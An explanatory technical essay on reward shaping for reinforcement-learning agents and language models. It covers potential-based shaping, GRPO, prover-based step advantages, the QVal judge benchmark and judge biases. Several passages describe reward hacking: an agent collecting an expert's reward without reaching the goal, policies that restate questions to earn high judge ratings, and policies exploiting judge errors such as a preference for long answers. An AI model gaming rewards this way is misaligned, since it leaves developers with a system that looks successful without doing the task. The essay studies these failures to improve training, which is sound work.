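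Given the same experience, the two agents change their estimates by the same amounts at every update. The unshaped agent's higher starting values add $\gamma\Phi(s')$ to its target and $\Phi(s)$ to its current estimate, so its error changes by $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, which is the shaping reward. In the finish-or-wait task with a potential of 1, the shaped agent starts with both estimates at 0, and its error after waiting once is (0.9 − 1) + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = −0.1. The unshaped agent starts with both estimates at 1, and its error is 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 1 = −0.1.

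The agents also behave identically if they choose actions using only the differences between Q-values in a state. The most common methods do this, such as picking the highest value with an occasional random action. Bahrpeyma cautions that the equivalence may not hold for neural networks, which don't store each estimate separately.

The result helps explain why even a terrible potential can't change the best policy, because it amounts to a set of bad first guesses that the agent corrects with experience. Wu's Q-shaping differs in that GPT-4o supplied separate starting values for different actions. A potential on states raises the starting values of all the actions in a state equally, so it doesn't favour any of them until the agent has tried some and seen where they lead.

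### Ratings that depend on the action

Judges of agents usually rate actions, and a potential can depend on the action as well as the state. The shaping reward is then $\gamma\Phi(s',a') - \Phi(s,a)$, where $a'$ is the agent's next action. The terms cancel as before, but the one left over now involves the first action:

$$Q'^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - \Phi(s,a)$$

Shaping subtracts the potential $\Phi(s,a)$ from each action's value. The potential differs between the actions in a state, so the action with the highest shaped value $Q'(s,a)$ may not be the best one. The agent has to add the potential back and choose the action with the highest $Q'(s,a) + \Phi(s,a)$.

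Without this correction, good ratings can do harm. If a perfect judge gives finishing a potential of 1 and waiting 0.9, both shaped values are 0 and the agent can't tell the actions apart. If the judge overrates finishing at 1.2, its shaped value drops to −0.2 and the agent prefers to wait. Harutyunyan and colleagues describe the same effect with an expert who wants to encourage one action. The expert gives that action a potential of 1 and everything else 0. Without discounting, taking the action and then another earns a shaping reward of 0 − 1 = −1, which discourages the action.

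### Can arbitrary advice be made safe?

Harutyunyan and colleagues wanted experts to be able to reward whatever actions they liked, without having to think in potentials. In their method, called dynamic potential-based advice, the agent learns a second set of action values $\Phi$ while it learns the task. These values come from the expert's reward $R^\dagger$ with its sign reversed, so they settle where

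$$\Phi(s,a) = -R^\dagger(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s',a')]$$

Rearranging this shows that the shaping reward $\gamma\Phi(s',a') - \Phi(s,a)$ equals the expert's reward on average. At each step, the method uses the latest estimate of $\Phi$ for the next action and the previous estimate for the current action. Harutyunyan and colleagues calculated that the shaped action values differ from the true ones only by $\Phi_0$, the initial potential. They concluded that if all the potentials start at zero, the agent can ignore the correction and still learn the best policy.

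In a test on a 20 × 20 grid with the goal in the bottom right corner, the expert gave a reward of 1 for every move right or down. When an agent received this reward directly, it got worse over time because it found a way to collect the reward without reaching the goal. With the new method, the agent learned faster than without the expert's advice.

But the two claimed properties can't both hold for all advice. If the shaping reward ends up equal to the expert's reward on average, the agent again maximises the task's reward plus the expert's. In the finish-or-wait task, if the judge's ratings are the action values, that total is 2 for finishing and 9 for waiting.

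In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) found the error in the proof. It took the sum from the first step of training, where the leftover term is $\Phi_0$, which is zero. For a state the agent visits at a later time $t$, the leftover term is $\Phi_t(s,a)$, the potential at that time, which is no longer zero. Starting the potential at zero therefore removes the leftover term only for the first state and action.

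They confirmed this on a 2 × 2 grid, with an expert that rewarded moves away from the goal. Over 50 runs, agents using the original method didn't settle on the best policy, even with more random exploration. Adding the current potential back when choosing actions fixed this, but the corrected agents then learned more slowly with good advice than with none. The potentials of recommended actions became more negative during training, so adding the latest one back subtracted more than the earlier shaping rewards had added.

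Behboudian and colleagues' own solution, policy invariant explicit shaping or PIES, leaves the reward alone. The agent learns $Q$ from the task's reward and $\Phi$ from the advice separately, and then picks the action with the highest

$$Q(s,a) - \xi\,\Phi(s,a)$$

Subtracting $\Phi$ favours the recommended actions because $\Phi$ comes from the advice with its sign reversed. The weight $\xi$ starts at 1 and falls by $1/C$ after each episode until it reaches 0. From then on the agent ignores the advice and learns Q-values in the ordinary way, so it can still find the best policy if it keeps exploring. PIES found the best policy on the small grid whether the advice was good or bad. On the 20 × 20 grid and a pole-balancing task, PIES with good advice learned faster than an agent without advice.

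The comparison somewhat favored PIES because the researchers tuned $C$ to the quality of the advice. On the small grid, they set $C$ to 5 for the bad expert and 50 for the good one. A developer who doesn't know how good a judge is would have to guess the value of $C$.

The closest equivalent for a language model is to reduce the weight on the judge's ratings to zero during training, so that the last phase uses only the outcome reward. But if the ratings have already trained the policy to wait almost every time, it may not finish often enough in the last phase to learn that finishing is rewarded.

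### What GRPO does with a potential

Potential-based shaping has no effect on GRPO if there is no discounting and the potential is zero at the end of each attempt. Shaping then adds $-\Phi(s_0)$ to the total reward of each attempt. All the attempts in a group start from the same prompt, so they all get the same addition. The group average shifts by that amount and the standard deviation stays the same, which leaves every advantage unchanged.

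If the judge gives the prompt a potential of 0.3 in the earlier example, where two of eight attempts succeed, the rewards change from 1 and 0 to 0.7 and −0.3, and the average from 0.25 to −0.05. The successes still have an advantage of about 1.73 and the failures about −0.58. With 50 steps per attempt, the developer pays for 400 judge calls and gets the same update GRPO would have made without them. If all eight attempts fail, the advantages are still all zero. Wiewiora's result suggests that this happens because a potential works like a set of starting values, and GRPO doesn't store any values.

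Anything added to an attempt's total reward therefore either cancels out in GRPO or changes what the policy is trained to do. If a step-by-step rating improves GRPO's results through the total reward, it can't be a potential that satisfies the theorem's conditions.

Training each step on its own return gives the potential a little more to do. Without discounting, the return from step $t$ to the end becomes $G_t - \Phi(s_t)$. In a policy gradient method, this number multiplies the direction that makes action $a_t$ more likely, $\nabla\log\pi(a_t|s_t)$. The potential doesn't depend on the action, so its average contribution is

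$$-\Phi(s_t)\sum_a \pi(a|s_t)\,\nabla\log\pi(a|s_t) = -\Phi(s_t)\,\nabla\sum_a\pi(a|s_t) = 0$$

since the probabilities always sum to 1. The potential is therefore just a baseline. It changes how noisy the updates are but not their average direction.

A good baseline is useful, and PPO trains a second network to provide one. If a state's rating is used as the baseline, it is subtracted from the return. When an attempt fails, a step from a state rated 0.9 therefore gets −0.9, while a step from a state rated 0.1 gets only −0.1, so the largest penalties go to steps taken when success still seemed likely. But on problems that the policy never solves, every return is zero and so is the average update, no matter how good the judge is.

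To learn from those problems, a developer could use only the immediate reward and the change in rating as a step's advantage, $r_t + \gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$. With no discounting, a step that raises the rating from 0.2 to 0.6 then gets +0.4 even if the attempt fails. This replaces the actual outcome with the judge's forecast, so the forecast has to be accurate. If the judge rates $s$ in the finish-or-wait task at 1.2 instead of 1, and the discount is 0.9, finishing gets 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 and waiting gets 0.9 × 1.2 − 1.2 = −0.12, so the update favours waiting. Summed over the whole attempt, the same shaped rewards still favour finishing, at −0.2 against −1.2 for waiting forever. The theorem's guarantee applies to this sum, so a method that looks only at single steps loses it.

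### Language-model scores as potentials

Several 2026 papers use a model's scores as potentials, or claim to. They differ in how well they meet the theorem's conditions.

Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, propose an agent whose language model splits a task into subgoals and scores, from 0 to 1, how close the agent is to completing the current one. The potential is this score times a constant. They argue that the scores can be arbitrarily wrong without changing the best policy, and they check this on a task with three states. Moving forward twice reaches the end and gives a reward of 1. The other action gives a reward of −0.1 and returns the agent to the start. With a discount of 0.9, the best policy is to move forward both times, for a discounted return of 0.9.

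| Potential | Value of the best policy with shaping | Best policy unchanged? |
|---|---|---|
| Zero everywhere | 0.90 | Yes |
| One everywhere | 0.71 | Yes |
| Sign-flipped | 1.40 | Yes |
| Adversarial, 10 to 20 times the size of the reward | −5.05 | Yes |

The second row shows a problem with this apparently strong support. With a potential of 0 at the terminal state and 1 everywhere else, the shaped value would be 0.9 − 1 = −0.1. The reported value is 0.9 − 1 + 0.81 = 0.71, where 0.81 is the discounted value of a terminal potential of 1. The proof assumes that this last term vanishes because the discounting goes on forever, but here the attempt ends after two steps. The best policy stayed the best because none of the four terminal potentials was low enough to change that. With a terminal potential below about −1.7, going round in circles would have been better than finishing.

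In the proposed system the scores are never negative, so the more likely failure is that the agent ends an attempt in a state that merely scores well. The shaping formula also causes trouble when the subgoal changes. It scores a state against the old subgoal when the agent arrives and scores the same state against the new subgoal when the agent leaves, so the two scores don't cancel. An agent that has just completed one subgoal and not started the next keeps a bonus of nearly the full potential, which could make it worthwhile to complete unnecessary subgoals. Setting the potential to zero at the end of an attempt is a simple fix for the first problem, and scoring each arrival against the new subgoal is a simple fix for the second. Hounwanou and colleagues switched shaping off in their only training experiment because the judge was too slow, so that experiment doesn't test the idea.

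*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) comes much closer to meeting the conditions. A small vision-language model compares pairs of images of a robot arm and picks the one nearer to the goal. A second model learns a score from these preferences, and the system scales the score to between 0 and 0.9 and uses it as the potential. The potential is zero at terminal states. Attempts at these tasks end only when time runs out, so the potential has to be zero then too.

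The potential also changes during training, as the system collects more preferences. After each change, the system recalculates all the stored shaping rewards with the new version. Bahrpeyma explains that if both halves of a shaping reward come from the same version of the potential, the agent faces a valid shaped task. If the system kept the old score for the departure and used a new one for the arrival, the terms wouldn't cancel. Even with the correct procedure, the rewards keep changing as the agent learns, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that a neural network will learn successfully from them.

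In Müller and Kudenko's experiments, the potential sped up learning compared with the sparse reward alone. When they instead added a score learned from the same kind of preferences directly to the sparse reward, it helped on two of five tasks but hindered learning a good policy on the other three. When they replaced the vision-language model with a program whose preferences were always wrong, agents using the potential did poorly at first but still learned to open the door, consistent with the theorem.

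Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, apply a similar argument to language models trained with GRPO. Their judge gives the written reasoning a quality score $q$ between 0 and 1, and the reward for an attempt is

$$R = r_v\,(1 - \alpha + \alpha q)$$

where $r_v$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\alpha$ is 0.2. A wrong answer therefore earns nothing, and a correct one earns between 0.8 and 1.

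They present this as potential-based shaping and offer a proof that the set of best policies stays the same, but the proof doesn't apply to their reward. The potential they define depends on whether the final answer is correct, which isn't known in the middle of an attempt, and it isn't zero at the end. In their own derivation, the shaping rewards add up to the judge's score for the finished response, a term that must vanish for the theorem to hold. Their results also suggest that the reward isn't potential-based shaping. Training with the score improved average performance by about 2 to 4 percentage points over the correctness check alone, whereas a true potential would have left GRPO's advantages unchanged.

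Under this reward, every correct answer earns more than any wrong one, so a policy that could always produce the highest-scoring correct response would also get every answer right. Real policies make mistakes, however, and quality can then outweigh accuracy. A way of reasoning that is always correct but scores 0.2 for quality earns 0.84, while one that is correct 90% of the time and scores 0.95 earns 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.89 on average, so training favours the less accurate one. With $\alpha$ at 0.2, this can reduce accuracy by at most a fifth of what is achievable. Some developers may accept that in return for better reasoning, but a real potential would have avoided the trade-off.

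### The same best policy, sooner or later

Even a potential that meets all the conditions can slow learning, as Wiewiora warned in 2003. The theorem covers which policy is best, but not how long the agent takes to find it. If the agent's Q-values start too low, the time it takes to first reach the goal may grow exponentially with the size of the task. In an environment without randomness, Q-values that start too high avoid this, because every action the agent has tried looks worse than the ones it hasn't.

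A perfect potential can fail in practice for the same reason. In their 2025 paper, Müller and Kudenko used the true state values $V^*$ as the potential on a 25 × 25 grid. The best action in every state then has a shaped reward of exactly 0 and all others have less, which should make the best action easy to choose. The agent learned quickly when all its Q-values started at 0, but when they started at 1 or −1, it hadn't learned the best route after 100,000 steps. With initial values of 1, it had to try every action, often several times. With initial values of −1, a poor action could look good simply because the agent had tried it first.

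Discounting can also make the shaping reward negative when the agent makes real progress. With a discount of 0.95, an agent that moves from a state with a potential of 0.90 to one with 0.94 receives a shaping reward of 0.95 × 0.94 − 0.90 = −0.007. The agent will eventually learn that the move was good, but at first the shaping reward discourages it. Without discounting, any rise in the potential gives a positive shaping reward.

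There is much less theory about whether shaping rewards speed up learning than about whether they leave the best policy unchanged. Bahrpeyma found only partial results on speed, such as a proof by Gupta and colleagues (2022) that certain shaping rewards reduce the experience one exploration method needs.

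## Which action value should a rating estimate, and how close do judges come?

In the finish-or-wait task, the value of waiting ranges from 0 to 0.9 depending on what the agent does afterwards, so a rating of 0.9 can be correct for one agent and far too high for another. Such errors hardly matter if the ratings serve as a potential, because they cancel. But if a rating serves as a step's advantage, the developer has to decide whose future behaviour it should reflect.

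### Who takes over after the step?

The obvious choice is the action value of the policy in training, which measures how likely the agent, with its present skills, is to succeed after the step. Policy gradient methods require these values. But the values go out of date as the policy improves. They are also little use early in training on a hard task, when the policy fails whichever action it takes, so every action value is close to zero.

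The values of an optimal policy don't change as the agent trains, and the action with the highest value is by definition the best. But these values measure how well an action turns out if the agent makes no mistakes afterward. Suppose a coding agent deletes a working module to rewrite it. That might be the best action for a perfect programmer, but it may make failure certain for this agent.

A developer can also choose a different policy to complete the task from each step. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Progress*, call such a policy a prover. To rate a step, the developer has the prover finish the solution several times from just before the step and several times from just after it. If the prover succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts from before the step and 6 of 10 from after it, the step's advantage under the prover is about +0.3.

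When a prompt asks a judge how promising an action is, it usually doesn't specify which agent will take the actions that follow. The judge has to assume one, presumably a reasonably competent agent, and the assumption may differ from task to task.

### Why progress, and why someone else's?

Setlur and colleagues argue that the reward for a step should be its advantage under a prover different from the policy being trained. Earlier methods mostly used that policy's own action values.

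Their case for advantages starts with beam search, which keeps a few partial solutions, extends each with several candidate steps, and keeps the most promising results. In their example, the search has two partial solutions and room to keep two extensions:

| Partial solution | Chance of success before the step | Chance after each candidate step | Advantage of each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.55, 0.50, 0.70 | −0.05, −0.10, +0.10 |
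| B | 0.30 | 0.50, 0.35, 0.25 | +0.20, +0.05, −0.05 |

A search that ranks by action value keeps the extensions at 0.70 and 0.55, both from A, even though the step to 0.55 lowered the chance of success. If the search instead adds each step's advantage to its action value, A's 0.55 drops to 0.50 and B's 0.50 rises to 0.70, so it keeps one extension of each. The policy would still succeed more often if it continued from A's extension at 0.55 than from B's at 0.50. The reason to add the advantage is exploration. With a limited budget, it can be worth following up a step that made a lot of progress from a poor position.

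In training, Setlur and colleagues multiply the direction that makes a step more likely by

$$Q^\pi(s,a) + \alpha A^\mu(s,a)$$

where $\pi$ is the policy in training, $\mu$ is the prover and $\alpha$ is a weight. The outcome reward supplies $Q^\pi$. A model called a process advantage verifier, which they train on the prover's attempts, predicts $A^\mu$.

If the prover is the policy itself, the extra term makes the average update longer but doesn't change its direction. Subtracting the baseline $V^\pi(s)$ leaves the average update unchanged and makes the multiplier $(1+\alpha)A^\pi(s,a)$, so the developer could get the same average update by raising the learning rate. With a limited number of attempts, however, accurate estimates of the policy's own advantages would still make the updates less noisy.

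In written reasoning, each step leads to only one next state, so the prover's advantage is the change in $V^\mu$, which acts as a potential. Adding these changes to an attempt's total reward would only rescale the outcome reward and shift it equally for every attempt at the same prompt. GRPO's normalisation would cancel both changes, so the prover would have no effect.

The prover makes a difference here only because each step gets credit for its own advantage and not for later ones. Assigning credit this way also loses the guarantee that comes with potentials. Suppose the policy succeeds 60% of the time after step $a$ and 50% after step $b$, while the prover's advantages are −0.1 for $a$ and +0.1 for $b$. With $\alpha = 1$, the multipliers are 0.5 for $a$ and 0.6 for $b$, so training favours $b$, even though it is the worse step for the policy.

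### Good provers are neither hopeless nor brilliant

One of the paper's examples is a pair of equations, $4x + 3y = 25$ and $7x + 6y = 49$. One attempt doubles the first equation and subtracts the second, which correctly eliminates $y$. Another incorrectly derives $10x + 9y = 25$ from the two equations. The policy being trained rarely reaches the answer from either step.

A middling prover is useful because it builds on whatever step it is given, so it reaches the right answer from the correct step and a wrong one from the false equation. A very strong prover ignores the false equation, solves the problem its own way and gets $x = 1$, $y = 7$ both times. It would have succeeded before either step too, so both steps have an advantage of zero. They also have an advantage of zero under a prover that always fails.

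Using a strong prover's action values works worse than using its advantages, because the values are close to 1 after every step, including steps that only restate the question. When Setlur and colleagues trained policies on such values, the policies rephrased the question and never solved it. The perfect judge in the finish-or-wait task caused the same problem.

A simple way to build a stronger prover is to let the policy make $K$ attempts and keep a correct one if there is any. If the policy succeeds with probability $p$, and a perfect checker picks the answer, this "best-of-K" prover succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^K$. Suppose $p$ is 0.10 after a good step and 0.02 after a bad one:

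| K | Success after the good step | Success after the bad step | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the policy itself) | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.08 | 0.27 |
| 16 | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 300 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.002 |

The gap grows at first and then nearly vanishes. In the experiments too, provers with $K$ above 1 but not too large improved the policy more.

A prover can improve the policy even if it is worse at the task. Suppose the policy succeeds 50% of the time after a sound step and 45% after a flawed one, because it often corrects its own mistakes. A weaker model that never corrects mistakes might succeed 30% of the time after the sound step and 5% after the flawed one. Its success rates separate the two steps by 25 percentage points instead of 5. Setlur and colleagues' theory requires that the prover distinguish the policy's steps and that its advantages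 broadly agree with the policy's own. If the weaker model could use only a different method, and failed after the steps that suit the policy, its ratings would discourage those steps.

*Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) learns the action values of a policy that picks every action uniformly at random. If the text only grows and the final reward is 1 or 0, this policy's value is above zero exactly when some continuation reaches a right answer. An agent that always picks the highest-valued action therefore never reaches a dead end. But the values are tiny. With 50 steps, ten options at each and a single correct path, the random policy's chance of success at the start is $10^{-50}$, and no judge scoring from 0 to 10 could express differences on that scale.

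### What the prover gained

Setlur and colleagues tested their verifiers on mathematics problems with Gemma 2 models of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. For search, they compared beam search using the verifiers with a baseline that picked the best of many complete solutions using an outcome reward model, which predicts whether a finished solution is correct. Beam search with the verifiers was more than 8% more accurate for the same computation and 1.5 to 5 times more efficient. The two methods differ in search procedure as well as scorer, so the verifiers may not account for all of the improvement.

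Online training was up to six times as sample-efficient when the verifiers' step rewards were added to the outcome reward as with the outcome reward alone. Final accuracy rose by more than 6%, whereas earlier automated step rewards had gained only 1 to 2%. Setlur and colleagues report that the trained models solved hard problems that the starting model couldn't solve even with a very large number of attempts. The saving in computation is smaller than the saving in samples, because the prover has to generate the verifier's training data.

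The computation needed to sample continuations can determine whether step rewards improve accuracy. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026), step rewards estimated from sampled continuations lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points in the main comparison, but raised it by 1.5 points when both methods made the same number of updates.

### An advantage left over from training

A model trained with reinforcement learning may already contain an estimate of the advantage. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares the probabilities a model assigns to an action before and after this training. If training made the action more likely, it was presumably a good action. Under certain assumptions, this comparison gives the advantage exactly.

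Many training methods maximise the reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model $\pi_0$. The penalty for an action is $\beta \log(\pi(a|s)/\pi_0(a|s))$, where $\beta$ sets its strength. The policy that strikes the best balance is

$$\tilde\pi^*(a|s) = \pi_0(a|s)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\tilde Q^*(s,a) - \tilde V^*(s)}{\beta}\right)$$

The tildes mark values that count the penalty as well as the reward. Taking logarithms gives

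$$\beta \log\frac{\tilde\pi^*(a|s)}{\pi_0(a|s)} = \tilde Q^*(s,a) - \tilde V^*(s) = \tilde A^*(s,a)$$

Suppose the starting model picks each of two actions half the time, their action values are 1 and 0, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The best trained policy then picks the good action 88.1% of the time. The good action's advantage is half the logarithm of 0.881/0.5, or 0.28, and the bad action's is half the logarithm of 0.119/0.5, or −0.72. The advantages differ by exactly 1, as the action values do.

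Earlier derivations used the same ratio to recover the reward itself, but this works only if each action has one possible result. Oh and colleagues show that the ratio still gives the advantage when results are random, as they are for an agent that waits for a user's reply or a tool's output.

The advantage, though, is for the policy that best solves the penalised problem, under the reward that the developer used in that earlier training. If the developer rewarded a mixture of mathematics and pleasant conversation, the ratio measures progress towards those, even when the agent is now booking flights.

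The other assumptions, that the starting model gives every action some probability and that the trained model is optimal, are demanding. Real training stops well before the optimum. Developers rarely release the checkpoint from before the last stage of training, so Oh and colleagues used public pairs such as Qwen3.5-9B and its base version. They advise against pairs that are too far apart, because general differences in style hide the signal, and against pairs that are too close, because there is little signal.

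They also extend the result to methods such as DAPO that limit the size of each update instead of charging a penalty. I'd be a little wary of that step if the proof is all there is to go on: 

a policy can stay close to its starting point without being the best solution to the penalised problem, and a limit on each update doesn't limit the drift over a whole training run.

The ratio still did well in practice. Oh and colleagues used it to pick the best of eight attempts, to predict whether an attempt would fail, and to find the step where a team of agents went wrong. Across five benchmarks and four model families, it outperformed dedicated reward models and measures of the model's confidence. The researchers chose the best-performing way of combining token scores for each task, which somewhat inflates the results. They didn't train an agent on the ratio.

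### QVal: ranking actions without training anything

None of this shows how well a prompted judge estimates action values. Researchers usually test a rating method by training an agent with it, but this is expensive, and the result depends on the rest of the training set-up as well as the quality of the ratings. *QVal* (Hernández-Gutiérrez, Merler and colleagues, 2026) tests rating methods without training an agent, by checking whether a method's scores rank several candidate actions in a given state in the same order as the Q-values of a strong reference policy.

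They presented the same study at the ICML conference as *SignalBench*. Its released data cover four environments:

| Environment | Kind of task | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Household chores in a text game | 100 |
| TerminalBench | Work at a computer's command line | 100 |
| FrozenLake | Crossing a grid without falling into holes | 239 |
| OpenApps | Using apps through their interface | 94 |

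According to the data card, *signalbench alfworld*, the reference values for ALFWorld are Monte Carlo estimates under a scripted policy, meaning that a hand-written program continued play after each action. The data include 377 candidate actions for the 100 states, or almost four per state.

The values on the card are powers of 0.95, which fits a reward of 1 for finishing the chore and a discount factor of 0.95. In one chore, the agent has to put a peppershaker in a drawer and is standing at the cabinet that holds it. Taking the peppershaker has a value of 0.857, or $0.95^3$, because three more actions finish the chore: walking to the drawer, opening it and putting the peppershaker in.

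Without a discount, a prover that always succeeds, such as a program that completes every chore, would give every harmless action a value of 1. The discount lowers the value by 5% for each wasted move, so the program's values still separate good actions from pointless ones. But the labels then reward speed, which the undiscounted training common for language models doesn't.

A strong reference policy may not be the best one. In another task, the agent has to find a watch and put it in a safe. Early on, going to drawer 1 has a value of 0.158 under the scripted program, which needs 36 more actions to finish. The agent in the recorded attempt needed only about 14, for a value of 0.49. The agent may have been lucky, but a judge that expected a quick search would have looked wrong when compared with the program's value, even though it was right about the agent's.

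The labels also contain some noise. In the same task, examining the closed drawer has a label of 0, yet the resulting state has a value of 0.17. They can't both be accurate, because the program continues from the same position in both cases. The card describes the labels as "max-aggregated", which probably means that each one keeps the best continuation instead of the average. If so, the labels overrate risky actions.

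Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues compared 21 rating methods from seven families, using six open-weight models, in more than 1,200 evaluations. The methods included the model's own confidence, the similarity between a situation and the goal, and self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own outputs. Prompting a model for a rating consistently beat the more elaborate methods from recent papers. Methods from the same family scored similarly, so the choice of family mattered more than the refinements within it. These findings held for small and large models, in all four environments, and for text and images.

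Prompted ratings may do better than confidence scores because a model can be confident in a bad action. They may do better than similarity to the goal because a prompted model can take into account that the agent has to walk away from a door to fetch its key. Prompted ratings can still be inaccurate, though, and some of the lower-ranked methods may train agents better than their rankings suggest.

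### A small ranking example

Suppose there are four candidate actions at the peppershaker cabinet. The reference values and the two judges' scores here are invented:

| Action | Reference Q-value | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the peppershaker | 0.86 | 9 | 8 |
| Examine the cabinet | 0.81 | 6 | 9 |
| Go to drawer 1 | 0.77 | 7 | 5 |
| Go to the countertop | 0.70 | 2 | 2 |

Kendall's rank correlation, a standard measure, is the number of pairs of actions ranked in the right order minus the number ranked in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. Four actions make six pairs. Judge A ranks five of them correctly and reverses one, the cabinet and the drawer, so its correlation is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. A perfect ranking gives 1, a reversed one gives −1, and random scores give 0 on average.

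Spearman's version uses the differences $d$ between the two sets of ranks, with $n$ actions:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Judge A's ranks are off by one for two actions, so $\rho = 1 - 12/60 = 0.8$.

Judge B also swaps one neighbouring pair and gets the same 0.67 and 0.8, but its swap is at the top of the list. An agent that follows judge A takes the peppershaker, while one that follows judge B examines the cabinet.

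It also matters whether a judge is tested on comparing actions within one state or across states, because choosing an action depends on the ranking within a state. Across states, a judge can score well by noticing that a task is nearly finished, since the reference values in ALFWorld range from below 0.2 early in a long search to above 0.9 near the end. The same judge might still fail to pick the best of four actions in a given state. The ALFWorld data include labels for both kinds of comparison.

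### What a good ranking leaves out

Rank correlation ignores the size of the scores. A judge that gives the four actions 10, 9.9, 9.8 and 0 has a rank correlation of 1. If training subtracts the average and uses the result as an advantage, the actions get +2.6, +2.5, +2.4 and −7.4. The policy learns to avoid the countertop but learns almost nothing about how the other three compare. A perfect ranking also doesn't prevent the finish-or-wait trap.

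The states in the test are also fixed in advance, but a policy changes during training and after a few hundred updates may reach states that no agent in the collection reached. A judge's accuracy on ordinary attempts is weak evidence of its accuracy in those states.

Finally, the test doesn't include a policy trained to maximize the judge's ratings. Suppose a judge rates 999 out of 1,000 actions well but gives the highest rating to one useless action. The error barely changes the correlation, but a policy that tries this action during training will repeat it. Some errors are also systematic, such as a preference for longer answers, and these consistently reward the policy for exploiting them. QVal is best seen as a way to discard bad rating methods before spending compute on a training run.

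### Agents that represent the better action and take the worse one

*Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026) found that models that chose actions badly could still, as judges, recognise the contributions of actions they had overlooked when acting. The tests used two text environments with at most 30 actions per attempt. The models succeeded only when the prompt asked whether each action had helped and showed the whole attempt, so they were judging with hindsight.

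Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, looked for the same gap inside the models as they chose actions. They studied Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-32B and GPT-OSS-20B in two environments. In Grid, the agent crosses a 5 × 5 map while seeing only the neighbouring cells. In WebShop, it searches a simulated shop for a product that matches an instruction. The agents often repeated loops of moves. On Grid, the 7B model did so in 81% of its attempts and reached the goal in 13%.

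Luo and colleagues used different action values in the two environments. For Grid, they used the shortest remaining path on the part of the map the agent had seen, treating unseen cells as free. These are the values of a perfect planner with the agent's knowledge. For WebShop, they sampled 40 continuations from the model after each candidate click, which gives the values of the current policy.

They then trained a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the model's internal activations, to predict which action had the higher value. On decisions where they compared the probe with the model's actual choice, the results were lopsided:

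| Environment | Probe right, model's choice wrong | Probe wrong, model's choice right |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | 34% to 58% | 0.1% to 1.8% |
| WebShop | 40% to 44% | 8% to 13% |

In WebShop, the models chose the better of two actions 49% to 55% of the time, about as often as random guessing would, while the probes were right more than 80% of the time.

Because a probe learns from labelled examples, it may learn to predict the answer from other information in the activations, such as the map, even if the model never evaluated the actions. In Grid, the probe did well even where the agent had to take a detour, which is evidence against the simplest version of this explanation, that the probe only learned which action moves straight toward the goal. The evidence from WebShop is weaker because word overlap between the product and the instruction was already a strong predictor.

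Luo and colleagues also tried to make the models use the information. Shifting the activations along the probe's direction had small and inconsistent effects, which suggests that the model doesn't extract the values the way the probe does. It worked better to learn how the activations naturally differ between better and worse actions, then add that difference while the agent is choosing. With the probe used to pick which action to favour, this raised the 32B model's average WebShop reward from 0.358 to 0.452.

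## What errors do judges make that averaging does not remove?

Prompted ratings did best in QVal, but a judge can win that comparison and still make many mistakes. Some are random, so the rating changes if the system asks again. Others are biases, which push the rating the same way whenever a certain feature is present, such as a confident closing message. If a rating has a bias of $b$ and random variation with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average of $n$ independent ratings has an expected squared error of

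$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

A single rating with a bias of 1 point and a standard deviation of 2 has an expected squared error of 5. Averaging 16 such ratings reduces the error to 1.25, but no number of ratings reduces it below 1.

A judge's bias harms training only when it depends on something that differs between the actions being compared. If a judge rates every action one point too high and the system uses the ratings as advantages, subtracting the average rating removes the error.

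### Asking the same question again

A judge can give different verdicts on the same input even at temperature 0, where a model should always pick its most likely next token. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), two judges compared the same answers from two models ten times, and some verdicts changed between runs. The same model still won overall in all ten runs because the random errors largely cancelled over many questions. That model was from a stronger tier, so the overall result might have been less stable if the two models had been more evenly matched.

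A judge can also be almost perfectly repeatable and still badly biased. For *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable of the 16 judges they tested for repeatability, scoring 0.992 out of 1. It was also the judge most influenced by the order of the answers. Asking it again would mostly produce the same mistakes.

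Repeated sampling can be worse than asking once for a probability. Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation*, had Claude Sonnet 5 judge whether web agents had completed their tasks. They measured AUROC, the chance that the judge scores a random success above a random failure, which is 0.5 for guessing. A single probability, stated after some reasoning, had an AUROC of 0.905, while the share of "success" verdicts in ten samples had 0.686. This is probably because the judge nearly always repeated its verdict on a given attempt, which left many attempts tied at 0 or 10 votes.

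### The first answer and the second

Researchers measure order bias by showing a judge the same two answers in both orders. Norman and colleagues report how far the first position's share of wins is from one half. On MT-Bench, a set of general questions with human preferences, this gap ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, which favoured one position about 69% of the time. Stronger models were usually less biased, but GPT-5.4 (0.083) was more biased than GPT-4o (0.045). The researchers had switched off the models' built-in reasoning, which may have affected the results.

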